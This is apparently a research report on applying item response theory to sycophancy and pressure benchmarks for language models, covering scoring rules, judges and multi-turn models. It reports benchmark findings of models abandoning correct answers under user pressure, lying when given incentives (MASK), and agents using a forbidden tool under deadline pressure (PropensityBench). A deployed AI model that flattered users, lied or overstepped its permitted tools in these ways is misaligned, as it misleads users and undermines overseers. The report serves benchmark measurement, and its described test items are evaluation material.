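# Calibrating Sycophancy and Manipulation Benchmarks with Item Response Theory

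## Why pressure benchmarks are hard to compare, and what item response theory offers

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. In the standard case, a model answers a medical question correctly, the user objects without giving a reason, and the model withdraws the answer. Researchers measure sycophancy with benchmarks, sets of test questions in which a scripted or simulated user pressures the model to abandon a sound answer, and they report how often the model gives in. Item response theory is the body of statistics behind large educational tests. Testing organisations use it to compare students who sat different exam papers. They estimate how hard each question is and how able each student is from which questions each student got right, and they place both estimates on one scale.

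Sycophancy research could use something similar. Suppose the yield rate, the share of cases in which a model gives way, is 12% on one benchmark and 50% on another. The two percentages alone don't show whether the higher figure comes from a weaker model or from the same model on a harder test.

How often a model yields to pressure can depend on the type of question and the length of the argument. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one language model plays a persistent but mistaken user who argues with the tested model for up to 25 turns. Within 15 turns, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra yielded on 12% of 100 questions that rest on a stereotype and on 53% of 100 questions that rest on a factual error. (The 53% includes two questions on which the model never stated the right answer.) On the factual questions, the rate rose from 25% after five turns to 65% after 25.

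The same model can score very differently on different sycophancy benchmarks. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three benchmarks on the same three small open models. The final version of Tülu 3 8B scored 45.7% on SycEval, in which the user rebuts correct answers in mathematics and medicine. It scored 93.5% on a set of opinion questions in which the user first describes their own views, and 74.0% on ELEPHANT, which tests for advice that protects the user's self-image too much. But the order of the models hardly changes across the benchmarks, and OLMo 3 7B is the most sycophantic, or tied for it, on all three.

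The ranking of models can also change between benchmarks. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google's Gemini is the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. The comparison is by brand name, so different versions of Gemini may account for part of the reversal. Recent models still fail often. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them in ten-turn conversations and found failure rates from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

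### What counts as pressure

A pressure prompt is a message in which the user tries to move a model off a sound answer or rule through insistence, authority, emotion, flattery, false claims or incentives, without sound new evidence. The evidence condition is hard to apply. *BASIL* (2025) observes that a prompt meant to induce sycophancy may carry valid evidence, and a model that changes its answer may then be updating rationally. For example, a user who writes "I'm a pharmacist and that dose is wrong" has supplied some evidence, but how much is a judgement call.

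*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) defines sycophancy as a violation of either of two formal conditions. A model is pressure-independent if, for a given question and body of evidence, the probabilities of its possible replies are the same with or without the pressure. It is evidence-responsive if its replies follow the evidence when the evidence changes. This definition is broader than ordinary usage, because a model that ignores good evidence would be sycophantic even if it never deferred to anyone. Resistance to pressure, the quantity at issue here, corresponds only to pressure independence.

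Researchers disagree about which borderline behaviours count as sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) identifies five main ways of measuring it, from a bare "Are you sure?" to invented personas, and warns that studies that define it differently are hard to compare. Researchers agree more on the clearest case. When Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours, the experts rated switching from a correct to an incorrect position after the user pushes back as the most sycophantic. They differed considerably on the rest, and the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect. Pressure benchmarks with a checkable answer therefore measure the least disputed part of sycophancy, which is a reasonable place to try to build a scale.

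In this report, a "manipulation benchmark" is a test in which the prompts try to manipulate a model. The term can also mean a test of whether a model manipulates its users. The outcome of that second kind of test is what a person believes or chooses, and there is no reason to expect the two kinds to share a scale. Jailbreaks are closer to the subject of this report, but Tang and colleagues distinguish them by aim. A jailbreak tries to extract forbidden output by adversarial means, whereas their simulated user is wrong and keeps insisting. The distinction is less clear when the sound position is itself a safety rule and the user pleads for an exception.

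### The Rasch model and the two-parameter model

Item response theory starts from a table with a row for each language model and a column for each item. An item is one scored unit of a test, which here consists of a question, the pressure applied to the model, and the rule for scoring its reply. The same question with a milder objection is therefore a different item. A cell contains 1 if the model held (kept the sound answer under pressure) and 0 if it yielded (gave the answer up or endorsed the user's claim).

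A yield rate is the share of zeros in a row. It ignores which columns the zeros fall in, and it is harder to compare across models when rows have gaps. Many studies score a model only on questions it answered correctly before any pressure, since a model cannot abandon an answer it never gave. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) did this with five models, so each model's rate rests on a partly different set of items. The gaps had little effect on the ranking in that study. On the items that all five models had answered correctly, the ranking was the same for single-turn pressure, and two adjacent models swapped places for multi-turn pressure. Two separate benchmarks, however, may have no items in common.

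The simplest equation for such a table is the Rasch model:

P(hold) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P(hold) is the probability that a given language model holds on a given item. The model's resistance, θ (theta), is not observed directly; a higher value means that the model holds against harder items. The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale as θ. When θ equals b, P(hold) is 50%.

The equation looks simpler after a rearrangement:

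ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of holding, measured in logits. A language model one logit above an item's difficulty holds 73% of the time, and at two logits above it holds 88% of the time. At one logit below, it holds 27% of the time. Since only the difference θ − b matters, adding 5 to every θ and every b changes no prediction. The zero is therefore a convention, as it is on the Celsius scale. Models can be compared by the number of logits between them, but it is meaningless to call one "twice as resistant" as another.

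*Item Response Theory for NLP* (Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) lists estimated difficulties, b, for film-review sentences that a system must classify as positive or negative. "The stupidest, most insulting movie of 2002's first quarter" is very easy, with a b of −2.46. "Still, it gets the job done - a sleepy afternoon rental" is also negative but harder, with a b of 1.78. Pressure items would probably show a similar spread, with a bare "are you sure?" about a capital city near the bottom and a fabricated citation about an obscure drug interaction near the top.

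Under the Rasch model, the ratio of two language models' odds of holding on the same item is exp(θ₁ − θ₂). This ratio does not depend on b, so the comparison between the two models does not depend on which items they faced. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, calls this test-free comparison and stresses that it holds only if the Rasch model fits the data. The chapter adds that, under the Rasch model, the number of items on which a language model held contains everything the data can reveal about its resistance, and knowing which items they were adds nothing. Anyone who reports a plain yield rate as a measure of resistance already assumes this, usually without checking it.

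The assumption is often false, because some items separate strong models from weak ones much better than others. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL model, allows for this:

P(hold) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The new parameter, a, is the item's discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of holding rises with resistance around the item's difficulty. If a = 1 for every item, the equation is the Rasch model again. A language model one logit above an item's difficulty holds 62% of the time if a = 0.5, 73% if a = 1, and 88% if a = 2. As a approaches zero, every model's chance of holding approaches 50%, so the item provides no information about resistance. Because items now have different weights, the number of holds is no longer enough to estimate a model's resistance. The odds ratio between two models becomes exp(a(θ₁ − θ₂)), which still doesn't depend on b but now varies from item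 to item with a.

Data from safety testing support estimating discrimination separately for each item. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected replies from up to 192 language models on eight benchmarks of harmful compliance, excessive refusal and truthfulness. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. Adding parameters for guessing and careless slips brought little or no improvement. This is good evidence that the 2PL model can describe how language models behave on safety items, but weaker evidence about pressure, because none of the benchmarks tests whether a model abandons a sound answer when a user pushes back. The main analysis also fits a separate 2PL model to each benchmark, producing eight scales, so putting several pressure benchmarks on one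 scale is an extrapolation from this work.

Both equations also assume local independence, which means that once a language model's resistance is known, its reply to one item doesn't help predict its reply to another. Items that share a context tend to violate this assumption, and four successive objections to the same answer share much of their context.

Item response theory is decades old. Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published the model named after him in 1960, in a book on intelligence and attainment tests. Frederic Lord had been working on a related theory at the Educational Testing Service in the United States since the early 1950s. The statistician Allan Birnbaum developed the two-parameter logistic form, which appeared in 1968 in a textbook by Lord and Melvin Novick. Lord's 1980 book on practical applications is still a standard reference, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues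 cite it for the method.

### How a weaker model can look better

Take two imaginary benchmarks. Every item on the gentle one has difficulty b = −1, every item on the harsh one has b = 1, and discrimination is 1 throughout. A stronger model has resistance θ = 1 and a weaker model has θ = 0. The equation gives these rates:

| | Gentle benchmark (b = −1) | Harsh benchmark (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model (θ = 1) | holds 88%, yields 12% | holds 50%, yields 50% |
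| Weaker model (θ = 0) | holds 73%, yields 27% | holds 27%, yields 73% |

The two figures from the start of this section both come from the stronger model, which yields 12% of the time on the gentle benchmark and 50% on the harsh one. If one laboratory tests the weaker model on the gentle benchmark and another tests the stronger model on the harsh one, the published yield rates are 27% and 50%, and the weaker model looks much better.

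The SPINE results contain a real example of this. Within 15 turns, DeepSeek V4 Pro yielded on 49% of the stereotype questions and 85% of the factual ones, while GPT-5.6 Terra yielded on 12% and 53%. DeepSeek was clearly less steady on both sets, but comparing its stereotype result with Terra's factual result, 49% against 53%, would make it look slightly steadier.

The four commercial models that Tang and colleagues tested fall in the same order on both question sets. In logits, the gap between a model's scores on the two sets is about 2.1 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 2.4 for Claude Sonnet 5, 1.8 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If all the questions within a set were equally hard, these gaps would be equal under the Rasch model, apart from sampling error. With 100 questions per set, each gap has a standard error of roughly 0.35 to 0.55 logits, so chance could explain the spread. This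 is a crude check on four models and a single benchmark, and the gaps in percentage points are about as consistent. Still, a pattern in which some questions are harder for every model and some models are steadier on both sets is the kind that would make a common scale possible.

### What a shared scale requires

The imaginary example gave the values of θ and b, but a real benchmark provides only the ones and zeros from which to estimate them, and the estimates can go wrong in several ways.

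Item response theory is useful only if the ones and zeros it starts from are accurate scores. Pulipaka and colleagues reran 400 SycEval questions with one model and had two different language models grade the same answers. At the strongest level of pressure, one grader flagged 93 answers as sycophantic and the other flagged 40. A response model fitted to scores like these would attribute the grader's errors to the questions or the tested model.

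Item response theory also needs kinds of pressure to have a reasonably stable order of strength across models. If a fabricated citation is harder to resist than a bare objection for one model and easier for the next, no single difficulty value b describes either item. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, audited SycEval's scripts and found that naming a particular answer in the objection raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. Two objections in the same benchmark category may therefore differ greatly in difficulty because of small differences in wording.

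A single trait θ per model is enough only if models that resist one sort of pressure tend to resist the others. Huang and Zhang (2026) give the clearest reason to doubt this in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They compared user messages that assert the opposite verdict with messages that merely dispute the answer, and found almost no relation between how the two sorts ranked ten frontier models (average correlation −0.01). A confidently stated opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38.1 percentage points, while a mild dispute moved it by 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7. One number per model can't reproduce this pattern, although two might. A scale with several traits is still useful if there are few enough to estimate and name.

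Because the zero is a convention, two benchmarks fitted separately have unrelated zeros, and a resistance of 1 on the first may correspond to −0.5 on the second. Converting one scale to the other requires shared items or shared models. Any shared items must work the same way across models, so that two models of equal resistance have the same chance of holding their position regardless of who built them. If one developer had trained its models against a particular objection, an item using that objection would fail this condition and make those models look more resistant than they are.

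Finally, the estimates need enough data, and language model evaluations test too few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that human testing datasets tend to have thousands of test-takers, while AI evaluations have many items and far fewer models. They had up to 192 models. Huang and Zhang tested eleven, Pulipaka and colleagues eight, and Tang and colleagues seven.

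## Turning pressured conversations into scored responses

To convert a benchmark's text into a response table of ones and zeros, designers must decide which conversations to use, which reply to grade and what counts as giving in. They have made different choices, which can change how resistant a model appears even when its replies stay the same.

### What the main benchmarks administer

SycEval's scripted objections come in four strengths. The weakest simply contradicts the model, and each stronger one adds to the one before, first a claim of expertise, then a justification, then a fabricated citation. The objection comes either before or after the model answers. A language model compares each answer with a reference. Any change in correctness counts as sycophancy, "regressive" if the answer goes from right to wrong and "progressive" if it goes from wrong to right.

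*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduces SYCON-Bench, which measures how many turns a model maintains its stance under pressure from a user. It contains 500 five-turn scripts. In 100 of them, the model has to defend an assigned position in a debate, and the user repeats the same disagreement four times, word for word. In the other 400, the opening question contains a stereotype or a false premise, and the user works through a fixed sequence of tactics, such as citing personal experience and then claiming that many others agree. GPT-4o labels each reply as consistent with the expected stance or not. The main score, Turn of Flip, is defined as the first turn on which the model departs from that stance. But the published averages range from 0.72 to 4.97, and a first turn can't be lower than 1, so in practice the score is the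 number of turns the model withstood. A second score, Number of Flip, counts how many times the model changes sides.

*PARROT* (Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni) puts each of 1,302 multiple-choice questions to a model twice, in separate prompts. The first prompt is neutral, and the second adds a confident claim from a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician, that a particular wrong option is correct. The model doesn't see its first answer when it gets the second prompt, so *PARROT* measures whether a claim steers an answer rather than whether the model retracts one. The follow rate, the share of questions on which the model adopts the asserted option, ranged from 4% for GPT-5 to 94% for Qwen 2.5-1.5B.

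*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has no answer key. Its prompts are requests for advice and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A GPT-4o judge labels each reply for whether it validates the user's feelings, avoids clear guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem. The published scores subtract the rate among human replies. On open-ended advice, models validated the user 72% of the time and humans 22%. The human label for a given prompt is the same for every model, so subtracting it doesn't change how the models compare, and a response table can use the raw label.

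It is doubtful that those labels measure yielding at all. Pulipaka and colleagues had a model write 50 pairs of equally warm replies. In each pair, one reply reached the warranted conclusion and the other flattered the user. ELEPHANT's validation judge flagged all the sound replies and 96% of the flattering ones. The framing judge separated these pairs much better, but in a second test it flagged at least 70% of replies in every style, including the correct ones.

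ELEPHANT's moral test is easier to convert into ones and zeros. It uses 1,591 pairs of posts that tell the same conflict from opposite sides, and a model yields if it tells both parties that they did nothing wrong. On average, models did this in 48% of pairs. The item here is the pair, since neither verdict alone reveals anything about sycophancy. (A model that condemns everybody gets a perfect score.)

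### Pressure to break a rule

Other benchmarks give a model a reason to break a rule. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models lie when honesty conflicts with another goal. Each of its 1,500 items contains a checkable proposition, a prompt that creates an incentive to misstate it, and neutral questions about the same proposition. The neutral questions establish what the model believes. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief, so a model that states a false belief consistently counts as honest.

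Ren and colleagues record evasive replies separately from lies and honest answers, along with cases in which a model has no consistent belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of items, and no model was openly honest on more than 46%, so at least 27% of Claude's results were neither. Counting all of those as failures would at least double its failure rate.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) has the model act as an agent with a task and two tools that could complete it, one permitted and one forbidden. The permitted tool always returns an error. Messages then apply one of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources, at increasing levels. The run ends when the model uses the forbidden tool or has faced every level. Small details of an item can change the results substantially. For example, o4-mini chose the forbidden tool 15.8% of the time when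 its name sounded harmful and 59.3% when it sounded harmless, although the warnings about the tool were identical.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which performance targets conflict with ethical, legal or safety constraints. Each scenario has one version that mandates the outcome and one that only rewards it. Violation rates across 12 models ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%. The two versions should be separate items, because a model that obeys a harmful order may still resist an incentive to do the same thing.

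### Which questions to count

Many studies keep only the questions that a model first answered correctly, which changes what a failure means. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of 1.2 million medical trials, applies this rule only to its multi-turn trials, where a failure means the model reversed its correct answer. In its single-turn trials, the user's false claim comes with the question, and a failure is a wrong answer that agrees with the claim. A model that never knew the answer can fail a single-turn trial by taking the user's word for it, which is partly a failure of knowledge.

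GPT-4's results on PARROT show how much the scoring rule matters. It adopted the asserted wrong option on 80% of all questions, including 54% where it had answered the neutral version correctly. Since it answered 72% of the neutral questions correctly, it gave up 75% of its right answers. Its yield rate is therefore 80%, 54% or 75%, depending on the rule. On a set of 100 harder open-ended questions, GPT-4 followed the user on 63 but had answered only 18 correctly in the neutral version, so at least 45 of the 63 can't be abandoned right answers.

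Keeping only the questions a model first answers correctly fixes this but creates a selection problem. On the 100 hard questions, it would leave 18 items for GPT-4 and 58 for GPT-5, and GPT-4's 18 are probably the easier ones. Item response theory tolerates empty cells as long as the reason they are empty is unrelated to how the model would have responded. That is unlikely here, because a model with a weak grasp of a fact is more likely to get it wrong at first and probably also more likely to give up a correct answer. The missing cells would then have contained a disproportionate number of zeros, so leaving them out would make a less knowledgeable model look more resistant than it is.

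The choice of questions can also change the results of an experiment on a single model. Gupta and colleagues moved a formatting instruction from the objection to the question and measured how much more often Qwen2.5-3B caved. The increase was 14.3 percentage points on the 42 questions it had answered correctly and 19.0 points on the 36 of those that a second model had also answered correctly.

A partial remedy is to establish the unpressured answer more carefully. MASK asks the model the neutral question three times, which screens out some lucky guesses. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) avoid the selection altogether by writing the first answer themselves. The model sees a short moral account, a verdict attributed to it and the user's reaction, then gives a second verdict. Every model gets the same 240 accounts, and each account is tested with each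 of the two possible first verdicts.

Huang and Cai also include a neutral user turn, because models drop planted verdicts even without pressure. OLMo 3 7B did so 46% of the time at the end of its first stage of pretraining. In one account, the user bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. Hermes-3 reversed the planted verdict there with probability 0.12 after the neutral turn and 0.94 after an opposing opinion, so the opinion clearly accounted for most of the 0.94. The drawback of planting verdicts is that they aren't the model's own, and a reversal may simply correct a wrong one.

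Corrections are a problem for ordinary benchmarks too. SycEval's published sycophancy rate was 58.2%, of which 43.5 points were changes from wrong to right and 14.7 were changes from right to wrong. One argument for counting both is that a model that adopts the truth merely because the user insists might have adopted an error just as readily. But an objection also prompts the model to check its working, and a correction made for that reason gets the same grade.

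Pulipaka and colleagues examined 20 replies that SycEval's procedure had flagged but their own judge had cleared, and found that nine were valid corrections. They also applied SYCON-Bench's scoring to 55 conversations in which the user brings valid new evidence, which it wasn't built for. It recorded a flip in 25, 14 of which their judge classed as proper updates. If resistance means keeping a sound answer, the cell for a question the model first got wrong should be left empty, and any correction recorded elsewhere.

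Yang and colleagues counted only right-to-wrong changes when they ran SycEval. They also used different mathematics questions, newer models to write the rebuttals and a different judge. Their 45.7% for Tülu 3 8B therefore isn't directly comparable to the original 58.2%, even though both are SycEval scores.

### Which reply to grade, and how many

A designer can score a long conversation by its last reply or by whether the model fails at any turn. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) grades only the last of five replies, whereas a PropensityBench run ends at the first failure. As a conversation gets longer, the any-turn failure rate can only rise, but the final-turn rate can also fall because models sometimes recover. In SYCON-Bench's debates, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed sides 2.63 times on average out of a possible four, so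 its last reply is a poor guide to whether it ever gave way. For o3-mini, which averaged 0.01 changes, the two methods would nearly always give the same result.

Longer conversations also make it unclear whether two models faced the same item. SYCON-Bench sends every model the same scripted user messages. In SPINE, Tang and colleagues use a simulated user that adapts each challenge to the tested model's last reply, and Nogueira and colleagues use a similar one. Adaptive challenges are more realistic, but a model's own replies then affect the pressure it faces, so an item's difficulty becomes an average over the challenges the simulated user tends to write.

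The instructions to that user also affect the scores. Nogueira and colleagues call a model sycophantic on a topic if its verdict follows whichever side the user takes. Across 13 models and the same set of topics, the median sycophancy rate was 50% when the user asked for the model's opinion and 79% when the user argued a side without asking. An item therefore has to specify the user's instructions as well as the topic.

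A language model's replies vary by chance from one run to the next unless the tester sets its temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. Çelebi and colleagues did this for PARROT, so each version of a question yields one reply. Gupta and colleagues drew 20 replies per item at a temperature of 0.7 and recorded the proportion that caved. They point out that if a model caves on 20% of draws, a test at temperature zero gives a rate of 0%, because the model's most likely reply is still to hold.

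Deterministic testing discards information that item response theory could use. A model that holds its position 80% of the time is 1.4 logits above the item's difficulty under the Rasch model, and one that holds 99% of the time is 4.6 logits above it, but both would probably score 1 on a deterministic test. Sampling 20 responses per item would estimate an 80% rate with a standard error of about nine percentage points, which is rough for one item but useful over a hundred. Each cell would then contain a count, such as "16 of 20". These are repeated trials on one item, and treating them as 20 separate items would greatly overstate the evidence.

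### Who grades the reply

Exact matching works when the model has to finish with a letter or a short answer. It removes the judge's errors but requires a formatting instruction. Gupta and colleagues found in their audit that such an instruction can change how often a model caves.

Free-form replies need a judge, usually another language model, and these judges have done reasonably well in published checks. Gupta and colleagues compared their judge with the majority vote of four annotators on 48 replies and found a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.63. Cheng and colleagues report accuracy of at least 83% for each of their judges, and MASK's automated scoring agreed with manual labels on 86.4% of cases.

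These figures are less reassuring for a model that rarely yields, because a few wrongly graded replies can make up much of its apparent yield rate. Pulipaka and colleagues compared two graders on SycEval. One flagged 93 replies and the other flagged 40, but they agreed on only 29. Of the second grader's 40 flags, 11 were on replies that kept the right answer but worded or formatted it differently from the reference.

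A judge also needs a threshold for failure. The FIGS judge rates each conversation from 1 to 4, and anything above 1 is a failure. Pulipaka and colleagues applied it to the SycEval exchanges and found some failures that SycEval's graders had missed, all rated 2. In these, the model reached the right conclusion but flattered the user, hedged or accepted a false premise. If only ratings of 3 or higher were failures, none of these exchanges would count.

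### The same transcripts, two different rows

Suppose a model answers six questions and the user objects three times to each answer. Rule A uses every question and records a 0 if the answer's correctness ever changes. Rule B uses only the questions the model answered correctly at first, and it grades the last reply.

| Question | First answer | After each objection | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
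| 1 | right | right, right, right | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | right | right, wrong, right | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | right | right, right, wrong | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | right, right, right | 0 | empty |
| 5 | wrong | wrong, wrong, wrong | 1 | empty |
| 6 | right | right, right, right | 1 | 1 |

The yield rate is 50% under rule A and 25% under rule B. If all six items had a difficulty of 0, the Rasch estimate of the model's resistance would be 0 logits under rule A and 1.1 under rule B. That difference is larger than the one between the stronger and weaker models in the earlier imaginary example. Rule A also gives the model credit on question 5, where it was wrong throughout.

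### What a benchmark has to record

Neither row can be recovered from a published yield rate. To let other researchers rebuild the table under a rule of their choice, a benchmark needs to publish at least the following for every item and every model:

- the question, the reference answer or rule, and every message the model received, including those from a simulated user
- the exact version of the model, its system prompt and its sampling settings
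- the model's answers without pressure, preferably over several draws
- the text of every reply and a label for each, with separate codes for evasions and unreadable replies
- the judge's version, prompt and threshold, if there was a judge
- the reason for any empty cell.

PARROT's software already saves much of this. It stores the raw replies, the results for each question and a file describing the model and settings, so a researcher with those files can rescore the replies without running the models again.

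## Response models for holding and yielding

A researcher could fit the 2PL model directly to a table of ones and zeros, but the model gives each item a single difficulty that combines the effects of the question, the pressure, the length of the conversation and the strictness of the grader. It also assumes that more resistance is always better. Statisticians have developed extensions that relax each of these restrictions, mostly for exams and panels of human raters. Studies of language models under pressure have used close relatives of two extensions, the explanatory and sequential models. The other two are a judge-severity term and a two-sided response curve, and applying them to sycophancy is an extrapolation.

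### Separating the pressure from the question

The linear logistic test model, which Gerhard Fischer published in 1973, replaces an item's difficulty with a sum of parts. For a pressure item, the sum could be:

b = question + tactic + turn

If every item has a discrimination of 1, the response model becomes:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − question − tactic − turn

In Fischer's original version, a question's known features explain all of its difficulty. Later versions, called explanatory item response models, also allow each question some difficulty that no feature explains. The tactic term is how many logits harder a question becomes when the user, for example, claims to be an expert instead of merely objecting. The zero is again a convention, so one tactic (perhaps the bare objection) and one turn must be set to 0 as reference points.

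Suppose a language model has a resistance of 1, a claim of expertise adds 0.5 logits, and repeating the claim on a later turn adds another 0.3. The chances of holding are:

| | Easy question (−3) | Hard question (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare objection | 98% | 50% |
| Claim of expertise (+0.5) | 97% | 38% |
| Same claim on a later turn (+0.3 more) | 96% | 31% |

The claim of expertise lowers the probability of holding by about one percentage point on the easy question and 12 on the hard one. A benchmark of easy questions would make the tactic look harmless, and a benchmark of hard ones would make it look powerful, although its effect in logits is the same in both. The explanatory model is attractive mainly because it has a separate term for the tactic. Without that term, the effect of pressure would be part of each item's difficulty.

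To estimate that term, a benchmark must test the same question with several tactics. A language model's resistance and the question's difficulty then cancel out, so the difference in its log odds of holding under two tactics is the difference between the tactics. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) uses the same cancellation to compare languages. It gives language models the same questions in several languages and assumes that translation doesn't change a question's difficulty.

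In some existing benchmarks, no analysis can separate the difficulty of a tactic from the difficulty of the turn on which it appears. SYCON-Bench's scripted user, for example, uses tactics in a fixed order, so a given tactic always appears on the same turn.

### A precedent from coding agents

A coding agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the program that supplies its tools, prompts and retries. Leaderboards report one score per agent, which doesn't reveal how much of it is due to the scaffold. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, separated the two with an explanatory model:

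ln(P / (1 − P)) = model + scaffold + pair − task difficulty

P is the chance that the agent completes a task. The pair term covers effects that the sum of the model and scaffold terms leaves out, such as a scaffold that suits one particular model. Bulut splits ability into these terms, and a pressure study could use the same arithmetic to split difficulty instead.

The data were 166 public runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Language models accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, scaffolds for 38% and model-scaffold pairs for 9%. However, 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so for most runs the data couldn't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Bulut therefore refitted the equation to the 35 runs in which every model appeared with at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. The shares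 changed to 81% for models, 14% for scaffolds and 5% for pairs. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where far more of the models and scaffolds overlap, they were 88%, 8% and 4%.

Pressure benchmarks could easily have the same problem. If emotional appeals appeared only with ethics questions and fabricated citations only with medical ones, the estimated strength of each tactic would depend heavily on the statistician's starting assumptions.

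Bulut's pair term also tests the explanatory model's central assumption, that the effects of the parts add up. The test rejected pure addition on both benchmarks, but the departures were small. For runs whose model and scaffold had appeared in the data separately but never together, Bulut's predicted success rate was off by 7.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, about the same as the 7.2-point error from averaging the same model's other runs. On Terminal-Bench the error was 4.1 points, but the comparable group there also included pairs that had already run together. In simulations, the error for unseen pairs rose from about 5 points when the pair effects had a standard deviation of 0.3 logits to 14 or 15 points when it was 1.0. Nobody knows yet where combinations of questions and tactics would fall in that range.

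Bulut also had to drop two runs with corrupted result files. Including them would have increased the estimated pair variance more than fivefold. In a pressure study, errors from a malfunctioning judge could similarly look like an interaction between a language model and a tactic.

### When the parts don't add up

The closest precedent on sycophancy itself is *Talked Out of the Truth*, which tested five language models on questions about images. Its regression has terms for the language model, the source of the question, the tactic, and whether the pressure came with the question or after the model answered. It also gives each question its own baseline. This is essentially an explanatory Rasch model, although the study doesn't present it as one.

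The effects in that study were not additive. The effect of a tactic depended on when the pressure came, so the study compares tactics only within each setting. The effect of timing also depended on the kind of question. Applying the pressure after the model's first answer multiplied the odds of sycophantic reasoning by about 2.4 on pathology images but reduced them on the other three kinds of question, so one term for timing cannot describe both. The regression also assumes that each tactic has the same effect on every language model, though under single-turn pressure the order of the tactics for two of the five models differed from the overall order.

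A researcher can add interaction terms for such cases, and a few do no harm. But if every question needs its own value for every tactic, the explanatory model becomes an ordinary one with a separate difficulty for each item, and a tactic no longer has a single strength across questions.

Explanatory models can also fail because the chosen features explain very little. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, estimated the difficulty of 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the answers of 1,000 language models. Nine features of the text, such as sentence structure and the density of names, explained 3.57% of the variance in difficulty. A neural network given the question and answer options explained only about 13% on held-out questions, so most of the difficulty apparently can't be recovered from the wording by such methods. The effects also varied by subject. A high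 density of names made science and mathematics questions harder but had no effect elsewhere.

This suggests that new pressure items may be hard to calibrate without running them. This difficulty matters less for estimating the effects of tactics, because the designer can apply every tactic to the same questions and give each question its own difficulty.

If items differ in discrimination, a tactic worth 0.5 logits on the latent scale changes the log odds of holding by 0.25 on an item with a = 0.5 and by 1 on an item with a = 2. Bulut used equal discriminations because the standard software for explanatory models requires them. A 2PL model fitted the coding data better, but its ability estimates correlated at 0.995 with those of the simpler model. Assuming equal discriminations therefore probably makes little difference when ranking language models, but it could matter more when estimating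 how much a tactic lowers the odds of holding on a particular question.

### Treating each turn as a step

Adding a turn term isn't enough for long conversations, because a language model reaches a later turn only if it held on all the earlier ones. In SPINE, Tang and colleagues end a conversation at the first collapse, so every reply at turn 20 comes from a conversation in which the model held for 19 turns. Filling the missing turns with zeros would be wrong, because a model that gave way on turn 2 would get 24 failures for one collapse.

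A sequential model treats each turn as a separate step and asks how likely the language model is to hold on that turn, given that it has held so far:

ln(P(hold on turn t) / P(yield on turn t)) = θ − question − tactic − turn t

P(hold through turn T) = P(hold on turn 1) × P(hold on turn 2) × … × P(hold on turn T)

The cells for turns after a collapse stay empty. A conversation that ends without a collapse, which statisticians call censored, counts as a success on each of its turns, and the later, unobserved turns are left out of the calculation. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) fits an equation of this kind to runs of up to 20 steps. It uses ordinary logistic regression with a separate term for each step, so the method needs no special software.

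A small risk of yielding on each turn adds up over a long conversation. A language model three logits above the difficulty of every turn holds 95% of the time on each one. It holds through five turns 78% of the time, through 15 turns 48% and through 25 turns 30%. GPT-5.6 Terra's rates on SPINE's factual questions were fairly close, at 75%, 47% and 35%. Between turns 15 and 25 it yielded on 12 more questions, while a constant risk would predict about 18. This difference hints that the risk may not be constant, but it could be chance.

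A falling risk of yielding doesn't necessarily mean that the user's later arguments are weaker. Suppose a language model has a 20% chance of yielding per turn on half the questions and a 2% chance on the other half. Its average risk is 11% on the first turn. After ten turns, most of the conversations in which it hasn't yielded are about the easier questions, so the average risk has dropped to 4%, although no question has become easier. A sequential model with a separate difficulty for each question can distinguish this selection from a real change in the pressure if enough language models answer the same questions.

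The timing of failures is a good reason to do this extra work. Pulipaka and colleagues found that only 6% of the sycophancy failures the judge cited in FIGS were in the model's first reply, while 57% to 63% were in the last two. The judge quotes the clearest failure, which isn't always the earliest, so some of these failures may have begun sooner.

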